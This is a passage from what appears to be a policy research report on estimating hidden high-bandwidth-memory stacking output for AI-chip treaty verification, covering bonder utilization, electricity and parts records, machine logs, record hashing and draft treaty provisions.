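In those remaining hours, the bonders could have placed 11.8 million dies, enough for about 930,000 good stacks. If records from the rest of the line showed that the bonders spent 12,000 of those hours waiting for dies, the undeclared output could be at most about 220,000 stacks. Because the plant has to account for the difference between a typical and a maximum running fraction, the inspector does not need to choose between them.

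Industry-wide estimates cannot separate idle time from hidden production in this way. Epoch AI's component data include an "Other" row for supply not attributed to the four designers it tracks. This row combines purchases by other companies, unused capacity, suppliers' stock and model errors, so Epoch AI advises against reading it as a precise measure of unused capacity. In the fourth quarter of 2024, "Other" rose to about 38% of HBM supply, which is consistent with reports of Chinese companies stockpiling before US export controls.

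The row could reveal a diversion of that size but not a small overrun. Epoch AI puts the chance that the four designers' HBM demand exceeded total supply in 2025 at around 5%. Demand could not have exceeded supply unless the designers drew on stock, so the model's errors must be large compared with the amount left over. An entirely undeclared line might not appear in the data at all, since its capacity would be missing from the supply figures and its products from the sales figures.

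### Evidence of running hours at inspected sites

Inspectors can't examine records from a line they haven't found. Records from declared sites still help, because inspectors can use them to measure a baseline instead of assuming one. If a concealed line later comes to light, its machines and suppliers may hold traces of what it made.

Staffing records are the easiest to interpret, because a payroll can usually show whether a plant has the four crews that continuous operation needs. Finding four crews rules out the factor of 2.2 and leaves a range of 1.04 to 1.65. A payroll can't narrow the range much further, because a crew has to be present whether its bonders are busy or waiting. Heavy automation also weakens the link between the number of crews and the hours a line runs.

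Testimony can supply information that payroll records leave out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says interviews and whistleblowers could provide evidence about chip production, among other subjects. The value of such testimony is hard to predict. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of the people involved. A line that runs around the clock involves more people than one with a single shift.

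Electricity use is a limited guide to output, because a clean room needs filtered, temperature-controlled air whether or not the bonders are working. Suppose such fixed loads account for 70% of a plant's consumption when every bonder is running. A line that went from two weekday shifts to the hard-run pattern would make 2.2 times as many dies but use only 18% more electricity. Going from 80% loading to the hard-run pattern would add less than 6%, which a hot summer could hide. The 70% is a guess, and a plant with a lower fixed load would give a clearer signal.

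Hourly electricity readings are more useful than monthly bills. If consumption falls every evening and stays low until morning, the plant probably has no night shift. If consumption is flat all week, the line may be running continuously or the plant may have a large fixed load. A meter on the bonders' own circuit would avoid most of this ambiguity.

Purchases of spare parts follow use more closely. Nozzles wear out with the number of dies they pick up, although their life also varies with the product and with how carefully technicians clean them. If a nozzle lasts 500,000 placements, the ten bonders need about 95 nozzles a year at a running fraction of 0.72 and 117 at 0.89. A 20% variation in nozzle life could hide that difference but not a doubling of output, so inspectors could use these purchases as evidence for or against a claim about shifts, but not to settle a dispute about loading.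 They would also have to allow for parts the plant keeps in stock.

Service visits on fixed dates are a weak guide to utilization, because a busy machine and an idle one receive the same number. They become valuable if the technician records the machine's running total of placements. At 750 dies an hour, a bonder can place at most 1.62 million in 90 days. If the total rose by 1.17 million between two visits, the machine spent about 72% of the period on product. A rise of 1.44 million would imply 89%. The rated speed is also no longer needed, because the total already reflects how fast the bonder worked.

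The most detailed record is a log of what each machine was doing. E58, a companion to the E10 standard, sets out how automated equipment can record its own changes between the E10 states and store the data itself (SEMI, 1997). It defines what triggers each change, so that the states mean the same thing on machines from different suppliers. With a complete log, an inspector could calculate uptime and loading directly, without needing a range of baselines. An error of three percentage points in a running fraction of 72% would change the output estimate by only about 4%.

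E58's additions to E10 cover only the decisions that automated equipment makes, so a bonder may be able to record that it is waiting but not whether the shift had any operators. SEMI also marks the 2003 edition as inactive. A treaty that relied on such logs would have to specify a current format and require a check that the plant's bonders could produce it.

Logs and counters are convincing only if they agree with records that other people keep. The number of placements should match the number of dies that arrived, minus those still in stock, and the number of dies in finished and rejected stacks. A mismatch would show either faulty records or undeclared output. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection against tampering with the chips themselves. The same caution applies to production records.

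*TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya, argues that a manufacturer's production records could be evidence against hidden chips. It recommends publishing a hash of the records, a short digital fingerprint that no longer matches if someone edits the file. Publishing the hash now, before anyone has a reason to change the records, would be more credible than publishing it during a dispute. The same method could be used for a packaging plant's machine logs, though it would prove only that nobody had changed the logs since the hash was published, not that they were accurate.

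### Production monitoring in treaty proposals

Published proposals cover tracking chips much more than estimating how many a plant could have made. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them. Six include some form of production tracking, three include inspections of chip plants, and two include caps on production. Five include monitoring of power consumption, but as a way to find hidden data centres. The comparison has no policy category for running hours or utilization, though a proposal could still mention them in its technical details.

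The most specific provisions are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A central technical body would coordinate monitoring of AI chip production. The monitoring would cover HBM and logic chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly, and would follow each new chip until it was installed in a declared data centre. Plants that the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that negotiators have yet to write, and its article on production contains no utilization assumption.

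The draft would also give inspectors a count of new equipment. *Article II*, in a version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes advanced-packaging tools in its definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment. Under Scher and colleagues' article on production, the treaty's executive council would have to approve transfers of such equipment between members by consensus, and transfers to non-members would face a presumption of denial. However, the definition refers to equipment for AI chips, and a memory stack is not an AI chip, so the annex would have to explicitly cover the bonders that stack HBM.

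If inspectors could count finished products at a declared plant, they would not need to know its running fraction. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories. Inspectors could not enter the sites, but they could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. This worked because each missile needed a large vehicle. An HBM stack is about the size of a fingernail, and Scher and colleagues accept that a chip's function is difficult to judge from the outside. Counting stacks would probably require inspectors or instruments inside the plant.

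Estimates of running hours also matter if the agreement limits production. Scher and colleagues would let the executive council cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could build up excess capacity and then break out of the agreement quickly. Suppose the council allows a plant to make 3.7 million stacks a year. If it assumes a running fraction of 0.72, it will permit ten bonders, which could make 4.6 million stacks a year if the owner left the agreement and ran them as hard as possible. If it assumes 0.89, it will permit only about eight, which leaves almost no reserve, so the plant would struggle to meet its quota whenever a machine broke down.

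As the draft's fallback, *If Anyone Builds It* suggests banning all new AI chips if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. A ban would be simpler to check because any production would be a violation, so inspectors would not need a running fraction to judge whether a plant had complied. Governments would still need one to estimate how much a concealed line had made before they found it.

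Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a covert plant for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. A stacking line is far smaller than that, and by the earlier estimate, 12–15 bonders could stack a year of China's expected HBM output. The line would still need DRAM dies from a large plant or a stockpile. Inspectors may therefore learn more about a concealed line's maximum output from missing dies than from assumptions about its operating hours.
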